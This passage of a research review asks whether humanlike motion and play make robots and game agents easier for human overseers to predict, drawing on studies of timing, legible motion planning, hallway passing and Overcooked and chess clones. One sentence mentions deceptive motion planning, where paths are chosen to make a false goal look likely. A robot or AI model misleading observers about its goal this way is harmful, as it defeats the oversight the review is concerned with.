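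Sixteen people watched these videos, which went blank for 400 milliseconds partway through the action. The action then resumed at the correct point, or as if only 100 or as many as 700 milliseconds had passed. Participants had to judge whether the timing was right. They wrongly accepted the early and late versions at these rates:

| Agent | Resumed too early | Resumed too late |
| --- | --- | --- |
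| Woman | 31% | 41% |
| Android with skin | 33% | 38% |
| Android without skin | 43% | 35% |

People more often accepted an early return for the exposed machine, as though they had imagined it moving more slowly during the gap. They more often accepted a late return for the woman and the covered android. The difference between the woman and the exposed machine was significant for late returns and borderline for early ones. When the action resumed correctly, people did only slightly better than chance for all three.

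Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the agents. Saygin and Stadler suggest that people may apply their internal models of movement more effectively to anything with a human form. Their data support the narrower conclusion that a human form changed what people expected, which made them better at catching one kind of timing error and worse at catching the other. In the previous section's terms, appearance changed the observer's model without bringing it closer to the agent overall. Motion may also shift expectations in the opposite direction. Saygin and Stadler cite a companion experiment with moving dots in which people caught early returns best, and late ones worst, when the movement was artificial.

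A humanlike body can provide extra signals. In *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task* (2025), Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues asked 28 people to predict where on a touchscreen the humanoid robot NICO was about to point. The robot stopped its arm after 60% or 80% of the movement. In some trials it also turned its head toward the target, and in others it turned only its head.

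The average error was 121 millimeters when the arm stopped at 60% and 84.8 when it stopped at 80%. Participants always did the 60% trials first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. They guessed more accurately from head direction alone than from an arm that stopped at 60%, but less accurately than from an arm that stopped at 80%. They were most accurate with both cues and fastest with head direction alone. With the arm alone, they guessed too far to the side, and head direction helped to correct this.

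Lúčny and colleagues didn't compare their robot with one that had no head, so their results can't show that a humanlike cue works better than, say, a lamp that lights up the target. The head helped because the researchers had programmed it to face the right place. If a robot sees through a camera in its wrist, its head could turn toward one object while its arm moves to another.

### Moving together with a robot

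A partner often has to move with a robot, which is harder than watching it. When people draw a curve, they slow down where it bends tightly. Researchers describe this pattern as

v = K r^β

where v is the speed of the hand, r is the radius of the curve at that point and K sets the overall pace. For human movement, β is about 1/3. Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026), in *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, programmed a robot to move a handle around an ellipse 30 centimeters long and 10 wide. They compared the human value of β with 0, which gives constant speed, and 2/3, which exaggerates the human pattern. On this ellipse, the radius is 27 times larger along the flat sides than at the tight ends. The handle therefore moved three times as fast along the sides as at the ends with the human pattern, and nine times as fast with the exaggerated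 one.

Eighteen blindfolded people held the handle and tried to follow it without pushing or dragging. They exerted the least unwanted force when the robot used the human pattern. The exaggerated pattern slowed down more in the bends but produced more force, so extra slowing isn't always better. But Edraki and colleagues studied slowing in bends, not before a stop, so their result doesn't rule out the simple explanation of the gantry-robot results.

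These forces are also a doubtful measure of prediction. The robot repeated the same lap every three seconds, so people could soon have known what was coming. In a second experiment, 41 people each practiced with one of the patterns for three days. Those who practiced with either of the two nonhuman patterns improved only if they saw a cursor whose color showed how much force they were exerting. Edraki and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to limits on how people control their own movements. A person may know exactly how a machine will move and still be unable to move smoothly with it. These limits give designers of exoskeletons a good reason to copy human motion, but matter much less to an overseer who only watches.

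### Giving a robot human timing

So far, "humanlike" has meant following a regular pattern that people know well, but a robot can also copy people's irregularity. In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) had people do a button-pressing task with iCub, a humanoid robot. Sometimes another person controlled the robot's presses. At other times, a program set response times that varied within the human range but were not distributed quite as a person's would be.

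Participants judged whether a person or a program was controlling the robot. When it was the program, they were right 50% of the time, according to Inverse, which is no better than chance. They recognized human control more often than chance. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that the robot passed a nonverbal version of the Turing test. They did not ask participants to predict when the robot would next press the button.

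If they had done so, the added variation would probably have made the task harder. If a robot always responds after exactly 500 milliseconds, an observer can learn this and then predict every press. If the response times instead follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, even the best forecast is off by about 80 milliseconds on average. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the average error and adds one bit to the entropy. The variation would help an observer only if it carried information, for example if the robot took longer over difficult choices.

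Other researchers who study how human a robot seems treat unpredictability as part of being humanlike. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, people watched an iCub that appeared to play solitaire. In the humanlike condition, it reproduced a real person's head and eye movements, including their unpredictability. In the machine-like condition, it repeated a single pattern, which the researchers describe as "extremely stereotypical and predictable". If asked to predict the next movement, people would presumably have done better in the machine-like condition.

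People may also expect more variety from an agent that looks human. In *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, participants expected more varied behavior from a person than from a bear-like robot, a small humanoid or a laptop. When a human-looking opponent played deceptively in a competitive game, participants tended to vary their own moves instead of trying to exploit a pattern in its play. People could therefore miss a pattern in a humanlike machine's play that they would have noticed in a laptop's.

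It is also unclear how much people notice in a robot's behavior. In *Can I get your (robot) attention*, Ghiglino, De Tommaso and colleagues showed 79 people two behaviors of a humanoid robot under two sets of instructions. Whether people noticed humanlike behavior seemed to depend more on what they expected than on what they saw.

### Judging what a robot can see

A robot's next action may depend on what it has seen or heard, so an observer who misjudges its senses will mispredict its behavior. To study this, Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See*, showed 155 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot with a face and two arms. An experimenter put a ball in one of two baskets, drew a curtain in front of the robot, quietly moved the ball to the other basket, and then asked the robot where the ball was. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before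 it pointed.

With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 people who looked at either arm expected the robot to point to the old location. They assumed that the robot, like a person, couldn't see through the curtain. With a transparent curtain, only 6 of 10 expected it to have seen the ball move. People seem to have been unsure whether the robot could see as well as a person, because nearly all of them should have expected it to see the move if they had simply assumed that its eyesight was like their own.

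The researchers also tested hearing, using baskets that made distinctive sounds. They conclude that everyone expected the robot to have heard the ball move, but the paper contradicts itself. They report that all eight usable glances went to the left arm, which, according to their description of the set-up, meant that the robot had not heard.

Participants then kept watching as the robot behind the blackout curtain pointed to the right basket every time and the robot behind the transparent curtain kept failing. At first, only 26% of their predictions were correct. This rose to 64% after they had seen the robot respond once, and to between 69% and 75% in the next three trials. A wrong assumption about the robot's senses therefore made people's first predictions much less accurate, but a single observation corrected much of the error.

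Telling people in advance what the robot could and couldn't perceive had a less certain effect. People who were told predicted correctly 63% of the time, against 44% for those who weren't. The difference was not statistically significant, so Thellman and Ziemke conclude that such information may not help much. But with only 74 usable glances, the study could easily have missed a useful benefit. For the blackout curtain alone, the information did make a significant difference.

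Thellman and Ziemke used the same robot throughout this experiment, so they can't say how much its humanlike face misled people about what it could see. People might also assume that a camera on a pole can't see through a blackout curtain. The researchers expect their findings to extend to robots that don't look human, and planned to study appearance later.

### From guessing tasks to oversight

A short guessing task can show that one movement reveals its goal sooner than another, and that difference can matter for safety. In the gantry experiment, people recognized the destination 410 milliseconds sooner with the human speed profile. An arm moving at one meter per second, roughly the peak speed of the robot hand in Huber's minimum-jerk handovers, travels about 40 centimeters in that time. A worker who recognizes the arm's destination that much earlier may have time to pull a hand away or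 press a stop button.

But every movement in the gantry experiment was normal and ended on one of the 20 fields. An overseer also has to notice when the robot is heading for the wrong field or is about to do something outside the expected options. A familiar movement might help, because any departure from it would stand out, but it might also encourage people to decide early and stop watching before the robot goes wrong. We can't tell which from the guessing tasks, because the robots never failed.

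The men in the gantry experiment also gave no probabilities with their guesses. About 22% of their guesses with the human profile were wrong, and there is no way to tell whether they were unsure or overconfident about those guesses.

The men also had little chance to learn. The simulation stopped as soon as a man clicked, so he didn't see where the arm would have gone, and he saw each profile only 20 times. Someone who supervises a real robot may watch thousands of completed movements in a week. The rapid improvement with Pepper suggests that such practice might remove much of the human profile's advantage.

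A better test for oversight would have people spend hours watching a robot that moves with either a human speed profile or an equally gradual nonhuman one. The robot would occasionally miss its target or drop what it was carrying. Before each movement, observers would estimate how likely it was to fail. Researchers would need to keep failures rare, because frequent ones would make people more watchful than a real overseer.

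Even that experiment would test only how well people predict the next second or two of a movement. An overseer often needs to know which task the robot will take up next, or whether it will ask for help when it runs into trouble, and neither depends much on how smoothly its arm slows down.

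## Robot motion planned for an observer

Engineers can make a robot's intentions clear without copying human movement. They can program the robot to estimate what an observer would infer from each path it could take, and to choose its path accordingly. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa published a theory for this in 2013, and researchers still use it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), for example, scores legibility with the same formula. Researchers can also use the theory to test whether people expect a robot to move like a person.

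### From a partial path to a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa start with the cost C of a path, which represents whatever the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low. This can simply be the path's length, or it can include a penalty for passing close to obstacles. The observer expects the path with the lowest cost, but a slightly longer one wouldn't astonish her. Each path to a known goal therefore gets a probability proportional to its predictability score:

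e^(−C)

The score falls from 1 toward 0 as the cost rises. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan justifies the exponential by the principle of maximum entropy. If a designer knows only the average cost the observer expects, this distribution adds the fewest further assumptions.

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to work backward. She has seen the hand move from its start S to some point Q, and asks how likely that movement would be for each goal. To answer exactly, she would add up the probabilities of all the paths to a goal that begin this way, then divide by the total for all paths to that goal. These sums are hard to calculate for an arm with many joints, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each one from its cheapest path. Bayes' rule then gives

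P(G | path to Q) ∝ P(G) × e^(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

Here P(G) is the probability the observer gave goal G beforehand, V_G(Q) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from the start to G. The expression in square brackets is the extra cost of reaching G by way of Q instead of going there directly. The larger this extra cost, the less likely G is to be the real goal.

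The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the movement, weighting each moment t by T − t, where T is the length of the movement in seconds.

Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for an object at (1, 4), while another object stands at (−1, 4). Paths are scored by length, and shorter is better. The observer initially thinks the two objects are equally likely to be the target. The hand can go straight to its target, passing through (0.5, 2), or swing out through (1.5, 2).

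| Halfway point | Length of path | Detour if the goal is (1, 4) | Detour if the goal is (−1, 4) | Probability of (1, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 2) | 4.12 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| (1.5, 2) | 4.56 | 0.44 | 1.58 | 0.76 |

For the straight path, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.44)) = 0.61. For the swing, it is e^(−0.44) / (e^(−0.44) + e^(−1.58)) = 0.76. The swing is more legible because it makes the goal clearer, but it is less predictable because an observer who already knew the goal would consider it only about two-thirds as likely as the straight path.

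These probabilities depend on how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. If every unit of length counted three times as much, they would be 0.79 and 0.97. A planner must therefore account for both what the observer expects and how firmly she expects it.

When a robot reaches for the middle of three objects in a row, the straight path is the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the other objects. To distinguish between two goals, the planner may move the arm closer to a wall or other obstacle than an observer would expect.

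Nothing in the formula refers to human movement. If observers expect a robot to reach as a person does, C should be lowest for a humanlike reach, but researchers have to find out whether observers expect that.

### Reaches by a dot, a robot and a person

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot on a screen, a person, or HERB (a mobile robot with a head and two arms) reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Each made both a direct reach and one that curved away from the other object. The researchers cropped out the person's head so that viewers couldn't follow the person's gaze.

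Some participants knew the goal and drew the path they expected before they watched. They then rated from 1 to 7 how well each movement matched their expectation. On average, the direct reach scored 0.8 points higher than the curved one, and the difference was clear for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa also count the result for the person as support for their theory, but they report a p-value of 0.28 for it, which is either a misprint or not significant. For HERB, the curved reach matched expectations at least as well as the direct one.

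The drawings point the same way. People drew roughly straight lines for the dot and the person, but a mixture of straight and curved paths for HERB. To find out why, the researchers asked five more people to describe how HERB would reach, and got five different answers:

- One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come from the right to avoid knocking over the other object.
- Another also expected a reach from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a human.
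- A third thought HERB was not flexible enough to reach straight for the object as a person would, and expected it to move one joint at a time.
- Another expected it to grasp the bottle from above, which would suit its hand better.
- The last thought it would push against the other object for support.

Most of these people seem to have assumed that HERB would move in a way that made sense for its body, but they disagreed about what its body could do. A humanlike reach would match an observer's expectation only if she thought the robot's joints, hands and caution were much like a person's, and evidently not everyone did, even though HERB has a head and two arms.

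This is a problem for any designer who uses human demonstrations to estimate what observers expect. An ordinary human reach would have been wrong for all five people, and no single movement could have matched what more than one of them expected. It is also a problem for a common shortcut in motion planning, which is to define the most predictable path as the one with the lowest cost, typically the shortest. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) defines it this way. That definition works for a dot, but with HERB the planner minimized a different cost from the one people had in mind.

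Other participants in the main study didn't know the goal, and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could name it. A wrong guess scored 0, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it was made. The average was 6.75 for the curved reach and 5.73 for the direct one, compared with an expected 2.5 for guessing at random moments. The curve helped, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

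The benefit was weaker when the person made the curved reach. Viewers guessed accurately but took longer to decide. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human motion that even a slightly odd movement makes them less confident about its goal. If so, the more closely a robot resembles a person, the less its designers can exaggerate its movements before observers start to hesitate.

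### How much exaggeration helps

The formula does not account for paths that are too strange. In the worked example, a hand that swings out to (10, 2) travels 19.4 units, almost five times the direct distance, yet the formula gives the correct object a probability of 0.88, higher than for the modest swing. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with a cost function based on squared speed, a planner can keep raising the legibility score by exaggerating the motion more.

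They therefore capped the cost and tested how high the cap should be. They made seven versions of the dot's movement, one direct and six with caps doubling from 10 to 320, and collected 297 valid responses. The legibility score rose until the cap reached 40 and then leveled off. The researchers had expected it to fall at the highest caps but found no significant drop. Judging by the individual answers, this may be because people shown the version with the highest cap tended to guess either almost immediately or only at the end, so the score revealed little about what they thought in between.

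In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement, guessed its goal and rated their confidence. They guessed more accurately and felt more confident with a cap of 40 than with either the direct path or a cap of 320. The researchers call the difference in confidence significant, but they print a p-value of 0.45, while their test statistic implies about 0.02. People who saw the most exaggerated version were also much more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. Similarly, people who watched an office robot take a long detour decided that it was going for neither coffee nor mail.

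This kind of doubt should especially worry an overseer, because she is less likely to notice a real malfunction if the robot's normal movements look like malfunctions. Even a robot with a clear goal can move in surprising ways. Pagliarani and colleagues give jitter, abrupt changes of plan and implausible recoveries as examples.

### Learning how a robot moves

People who don't share the planner's idea of an efficient path may be able to learn it. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 25 people videos of HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 places on a table, and told them to try to learn how it moved. Before and after this training, participants imagined HERB's reach in six situations, then watched three possible movements for each and picked the one they had expected, or none.

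Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. Another 24 people trained on a less natural version, in which HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. They improved from 34%, about chance, to 48%. When the more natural movement was also among the options, they still chose it slightly more often than the one they had trained on (48% to 43%).

Extra practice didn't close the gap. The group that saw 21 examples of the less natural movement was no more accurate than the group that saw 13, and the group that saw 29 did worse. Even with the more natural movement, training didn't help when the bottle stood at the edge of the table area, in places the examples hadn't covered.

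Dragan and Srinivasa define natural motion as motion that people can predict without training. They produced it by making paths short and keeping the arm clear of obstacles, not by imitating people. The less natural version was less humanlike, but it may also have been harder to learn for other reasons, so these results do not establish that humanlike motion is easier to learn.

Better teaching can reduce the difficulty. In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues used a robot arm that rotated one joint at a time, starting at the wrist. People without training picked the correct movement in 2.0% of cases and a more natural one in 89.9%. A group that watched 14 correct examples picked correctly in 52.4% of cases. Another group watched seven pairs of videos, each with a correct movement next to an incorrect one, and picked correctly in 70.2%.

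The groups had only about 20 people each, and the overall difference between the two teaching methods was not statistically significant. In new situations, the group that saw contrasting examples was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the other group. Horter and colleagues report that difference as significant, but their test seems to count each person twice. The improvement over no training is much larger and harder to dismiss. People began with a strong and wrong expectation, and after a half-hour session most of them overcame it much of the time. An overseer who works with a single type of robot could easily spend that long learning.

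Practice may also make people overconfident. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the training videos, people stood 7.35 inches closer on average. Their average position was close to the true safe distance, but half of them stood too close: five of the eight who had seen the more natural motion and three of the eight who had seen the less natural motion. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it makes people more careful. This is a reasonable worry, but a difference of two people is too small to show that the more natural motion led people to stand too close.

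### Working with a robot that signals its goal

A partner can use an early signal to begin their own part of a task sooner. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015) with 18 people who filled tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several colored cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with predictable, legible and "functional" motion. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist and turn on the way.

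When two cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. They took longest with functional motion, but the researchers had picked the least legible of several functional paths, so people may do better with ordinary functional motion. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

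The earlier start didn't save a significant amount of time on the whole task. Some people recognized the cup sooner but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. With experience, they might stop checking, which would save time for a partner, but an overseer may be better off continuing to check.

The participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct one, although the legible motion was designed to depart from what they would expect. A few said, incorrectly, that the direct reach had started toward the wrong cup. Another 16 people, who had no task, thought about the movement they expected before seeing both, and about 70% of the time they chose the direct reach as the one they had expected. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who found a movement useful decided afterward that it was what they had expected. Ratings of predictability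 can therefore reflect how easily someone worked with a robot, even if they couldn't have predicted its path.

People also saw intentions in the functional motion, which came from a planner that searches for paths partly at random. One participant thought the robot had "a mind of its own", and another said it "tricked me". A couple of people rated the functional motion the most intelligent of the three. These impressions did not help people work out which cup the robot was reaching for.

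A person who shares control of a robot can use legible motion to check what it is doing. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot infers which goal its user is steering toward and moves in a way that reveals its guess. Users put in 27% less effort because they could see when the robot had inferred their goal correctly and let it take over. The task took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Legible motion should also help users catch a wrong guess early, so the extra second is easier to justify when they are overseeing the robot than when the work is routine.

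### Passing a robot in a hallway

Pedestrians need to know on which side a robot will pass them, but they rarely need to know its destination. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two meters wide while a robot came the other way. The researchers compared five programs for the robot. They measured how early before their closest approach the person and the robot were on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 meters apart, and how much of the avoiding the robot did.

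| What the robot signaled | Time before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% |
| A side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

In a hallway, the direct path to one end is already the clearest way to signal that destination, so predictable and legible motion are the same. Signaling the destination was useless here because it didn't tell people which side to take, so a designer can make a robot's destination clear and still leave out the information people need.

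A clear signal seems to have mattered more than following social custom. When the robot signaled its destination or gave no signal, 76% to 81% of encounters followed people's usual convention of passing on the same side. When it signaled a random side, only 51% followed the convention, yet the paths separated about a second earlier.

However, the measure doesn't isolate what people understood. A robot that moves aside early creates more space even if the pedestrian ignores it, and the robots that signaled a side also did more of the avoiding. Goyal and colleagues added this analysis after finding no significant difference between the programs in people's ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot "wants to go". Some participants may have thought the question was about the end of the hallway, which was always obvious.

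Goyal and colleagues model a distracted observer by dividing the cost by a number λ. A larger λ brings the probabilities she assigns to the goals closer to equal. In the example of the two objects, a λ of 3 would reduce the probability of the correct goal to 0.54 for the straight path and 0.59 for the swing, so a distracted person should gain less than half as much from the signal as an attentive one.

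The experiment did not find that distraction weakened the signals' effect. Another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. With the most effective program in the table, the paths separated 1.54 seconds earlier than with no signaling, compared with 1.35 seconds earlier for people who weren't distracted. The distracted walkers rated all the programs about equally, so they may have benefited from the signals without noticing them, or the robot may just have moved out of their way.

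People can't use a signal they can't see. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni) therefore includes the observer's field of view in the planning, so that a particular customer can see the movements that reveal where a robot waiter is going.

### How people signal with their hands

A robot that swings its arm wide is copying a human habit if people also exaggerate their movements to be understood. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles five centimeters apart. In one condition, the experimenter sat across the table and worked on a laptop. In the other, he watched, and participants tried to show by movement alone which bottle they were reaching for.

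People took longer to reach the bottle when they wanted to be understood, an average of 750 milliseconds instead of 650. They opened their hand widest 59% of the way through the movement instead of 71%, and none reported being aware of it. They also often changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from above.

But the participants exaggerated their paths very little. The video analysis could detect only large deviations, of around 15 centimeters, and these occurred in just a few cases where one bottle partly blocked the other. Kebüde and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with more precise tracking, in which people who were trying to communicate deviated by at most 1.6 centimeters. Two people in a pilot test made wide swings, but they already knew about the research on legible robots.

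The researchers then gave these signals to a simulated robot arm and asked 30 people to guess its target. The score was the fraction of the video that someone watched before guessing correctly, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. With no signals, the average was 0.533. Exaggeration alone worsened it to 0.629, and combining all four signals gave the best result, 0.444.

This conflicts with the results for HERB and the dot, where curved paths helped. Kebüde and colleagues suggest that their exaggerated path may have been hard to read on a flat screen from a single viewpoint. They also cite a 2016 comparison in which straight movements could reveal a goal just as well as curved ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was. Exaggeration seems to make motion easier to predict in some set-ups and harder in others, so designers should test it from the observer's position.

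The score may also overstate the benefit of slower movement. Slowing down alone improved it to 0.504, but also made the video longer. If the robot slowed by about 15%, as the human participants did, viewers took slightly longer, in seconds, to guess its goal. A slower arm may still be safer for reasons other than earlier recognition of its goal.

Copying how people ordinarily move is therefore different from copying how they signal. A robot trained by behavioral cloning on people working alone would learn their quick reaches, which carry no deliberate signal. To learn the slower movement, earlier hand opening and changed grip, it would need recordings of people trying to be understood. Neither kind of recording would teach it the wide swings that Dragan and Srinivasa's planner produces, since people seldom make them.

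A robot that copies human signals could also learn a gesture without its link to a goal. It might open its hand early because the people in its training data did, even when it has not yet chosen an object. A planner that calculates what an observer will infer avoids this problem because it starts from the robot's actual goal. But its designers can also use it to mislead observers. Dragan extends the same mathematics to deceptive motion, in which a planner can favor paths that make a false goal look likely.

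## Game-playing agents trained on human play

Training a behavioral clone requires many recordings of people doing the same task. Such recordings are scarce for robots but plentiful for games, because websites store millions of chess games and researchers can log every keypress in a cooking game. Much of the research on imitation and coordination therefore uses agents that play cooking games, card games or chess.

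### How researchers use clones

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen. They put onions in pots, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it, and both earn points for every delivery. The kitchens are cramped, so a cook who misjudges where the other is going often ends up in the way.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues made the game a standard test of coordination with people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). An agent that practices only with copies of itself learns to expect a partner that makes the same efficient choices, so it does badly with people. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, trained models to imitate the players, and then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with one of these models as its partner. When paired with real people, this agent scored higher than agents that had practiced with copies of themselves.

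A clone can also be the finished product that plays alongside a person, or stand in for people when engineers test other agents. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested its agents with clones trained on Carroll and colleagues' recordings. Each clone learned from only three to five recorded games in its kitchen, so it can hardly have learned anything that people do rarely.

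Engineers also use clones as anchors, which keep a stronger agent close to human play. The agent seeks reward but pays a penalty for departing from the clone. Suppose the clone gives action a the probability τ(a), and Q(a) is the reward the agent can expect after taking it. The agent then sets its own probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ)

In the solution, π(a) is proportional to τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ), so a large λ keeps the agent close to the clone. Suppose the clone picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, and B earns one more point. The anchored agent picks B 32% of the time if λ is 10, 54% if it is 1, and 98% if it is 0.2.

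This penalty is the same divergence that measures how much an observer's log loss rises when she forecasts with the wrong probabilities. If she expects the clone's choices, her log loss on the anchored agent is 0.18 bits higher per forecast when λ is 1, and 1.60 bits higher when λ is 0.2. Anchoring therefore limits how much a stronger agent can surprise her, provided that the clone matches what she expects. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob et al., 2022) found that anchored agents in chess and Go were stronger than clones and matched human moves more often.

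### Predicting people without being predictable

An agent trained to work with people may learn to predict them without becoming more predictable to them. For example, Zhang and colleagues' agent had to predict the next state of the kitchen during training, which depends partly on the partner's next move. It later predicted human partners' movements better than chance, and more accurately for people who scored higher.

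The agent also adjusted its play to its partner's skill. In one situation, the upper pot held two onions and the nearer pot held one. With a well-trained AI partner, the agent tended to drop its onion in the nearer pot, since the partner would probably bring another. With a less trained partner, it tended to go to the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Someone who had watched the agent only with well-trained partners would probably guess wrong the first time it played with a less trained one.

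Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agent's choices depended on whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. For a situation s and a stage z, they calculated

(1/3) Σ KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s))

where π̄ is the agent's average behavior across the three stages. This is also the extra log loss of an observer who knows that average but doesn't know which kind of partner the agent has. It was significantly above chance in all five standard kitchens. So adaptation can make an agent harder for a bystander to predict. It might still help the partner, if the agent adapts toward what that partner expects, but the experiment did not test this.

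### How people rate their AI partners

In *CooT* (2026), Wang, Chuang and colleagues had 36 people play eight rounds of Overcooked with each of four AI partners. One partner was a behavioral clone. Another, called CooT, used its previous rounds with a person to choose its actions. People played with the partners in random order and knew them only by color.

People earned an average of 63.5 points with CooT and 51.0 with the clone. As collaborators, they rated CooT 4.0 and the clone 2.0. Half of them chose CooT as the best partner, while five chose the clone. A third agent earned only 40.5 points, but people rated it 2.7, higher than the clone, so the ratings did not simply follow the score.

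However, the clone had copied the moves of AI players, so its low ratings are not evidence against copying people. Three participants described the clone as learning or adapting, although it could not learn and chose its actions only from the current state of the kitchen. One wrote, "He acts stupid at first but learns very fast." That participant had probably learned to work with the clone and credited it with the improvement.

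Wang and colleagues asked participants about collaboration and adaptivity but not predictability. Among the 144 written comments, one participant called CooT "more predictable" and described the clone as moving "with less pattern". One might expect the opposite, since the clone is a fixed agent, but this is one person's impression.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to addressing the question. Their 73 participants each played one short game with each of six agents. After each game, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the agent "was consistent in its actions" and that its actions "were human-like". If humanlike play feels easier to predict, people should give higher consistency ratings to the agents they find more humanlike. The researchers don't analyze whether the two ratings rise together, but they report that people found their agent more adaptive than the others, and less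 frustrating and obstructive. None of the six agents was a behavioral clone of human players.

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, asked about predictability directly. They used a burrito-making game in which players see only the area around their own cook, so partners keep losing sight of each other. Their agent, PIP, estimates where its unseen partner is and what that partner will probably do next. Each of 66 people played for two minutes with PIP and with two comparison agents, in random order, and rated them from 1 to 7:

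| Measure | PIP | GAMMA | GOAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability | 4.83 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| Coordination | 5.01 | 3.68 | 3.26 |
| Adaptability | 4.89 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Overall | 5.27 | 3.45 | 3.18 |
| Points scored | 476 | 356 | 370 |

PIP led by a large margin in predictability, but it led by similar margins in every other category. People may have found PIP easier to anticipate, or they may have rated the partner they liked best highly on everything. The tea-making experiment with HERB suggested that people can rate a robot as predictable because it was easy to work with. PIP also wasn't trained on human play, so even a real gain in predictability wouldn't show that imitation helps.

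None of these three studies measured how well people could predict what their partners would do. Yang and colleagues could have tested this by pausing the game while the partner was out of sight and asking players where it was heading, since players already have to guess this during the game.

### Passing for human in a video game

People can also judge how humanlike an agent is without working with it. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of videos in which a character crossed a 3D game map to reach a target. In each pair, a person controlled one character and an AI agent controlled the other. Viewers said which character moved more like people navigate in reality.

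Viewers could tell two existing agents from people. Those agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. The researchers then trained a new agent with penalties for these habits and gave it finer control over its turns. Viewers could not reliably tell this agent from a person. All three agents reached the target in about the same time. The new agent had not copied any recordings of people.

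Viewers did not predict where the characters would go next. The change probably made the agent easier to follow because it removed sudden turns, but smooth steering would do that whether or not it looked human. In the solitaire experiment with iCub, researchers instead made the robot more humanlike by making its movements less regular. Behavior rated as more humanlike can therefore be either more or less varied.

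### How far chess moves can be predicted

Chess gives an idea of how predictable a faithful clone of people could be. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a set of models called Maia on millions of online games, with each model learning from players at one skill level. The models correctly predicted a little over half of the moves made by players near their own level, more than conventional chess engines, which look for the best move. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) raised the accuracy to about 56% with a model called Allie.

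Predicting about half of players' moves is impressive when a position offers about 30 legal moves, but Maia is still wrong almost as often as it is right. Some of the error comes from differences between players. Adapting Maia to individual players raised its accuracy by several percentage points. Better models may reduce the error further, so these figures don't set a limit on how predictable people are.

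If a chess clone drew its moves at random from its probabilities, even an observer who knew those probabilities exactly would mispredict nearly half its moves, just as that observer would sometimes mispredict the perfect imitator that picks A 70% of the time. If the clone always played its most probable move, the observer would be right every time. A human observer, who doesn't know the probabilities, could do much worse in either case, and these accuracy figures don't show how much worse.

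A clone that always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability also plays differently from the people it copies. Weak players make many different mistakes but often agree on the obvious good move, so the most common choice tends to be better than a typical player's. Maia versions trained on weaker players are noticeably stronger than those players. An overseer who expected such a clone to blunder as often as a beginner would predict too many blunders.

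### Lost conventions in Hanabi

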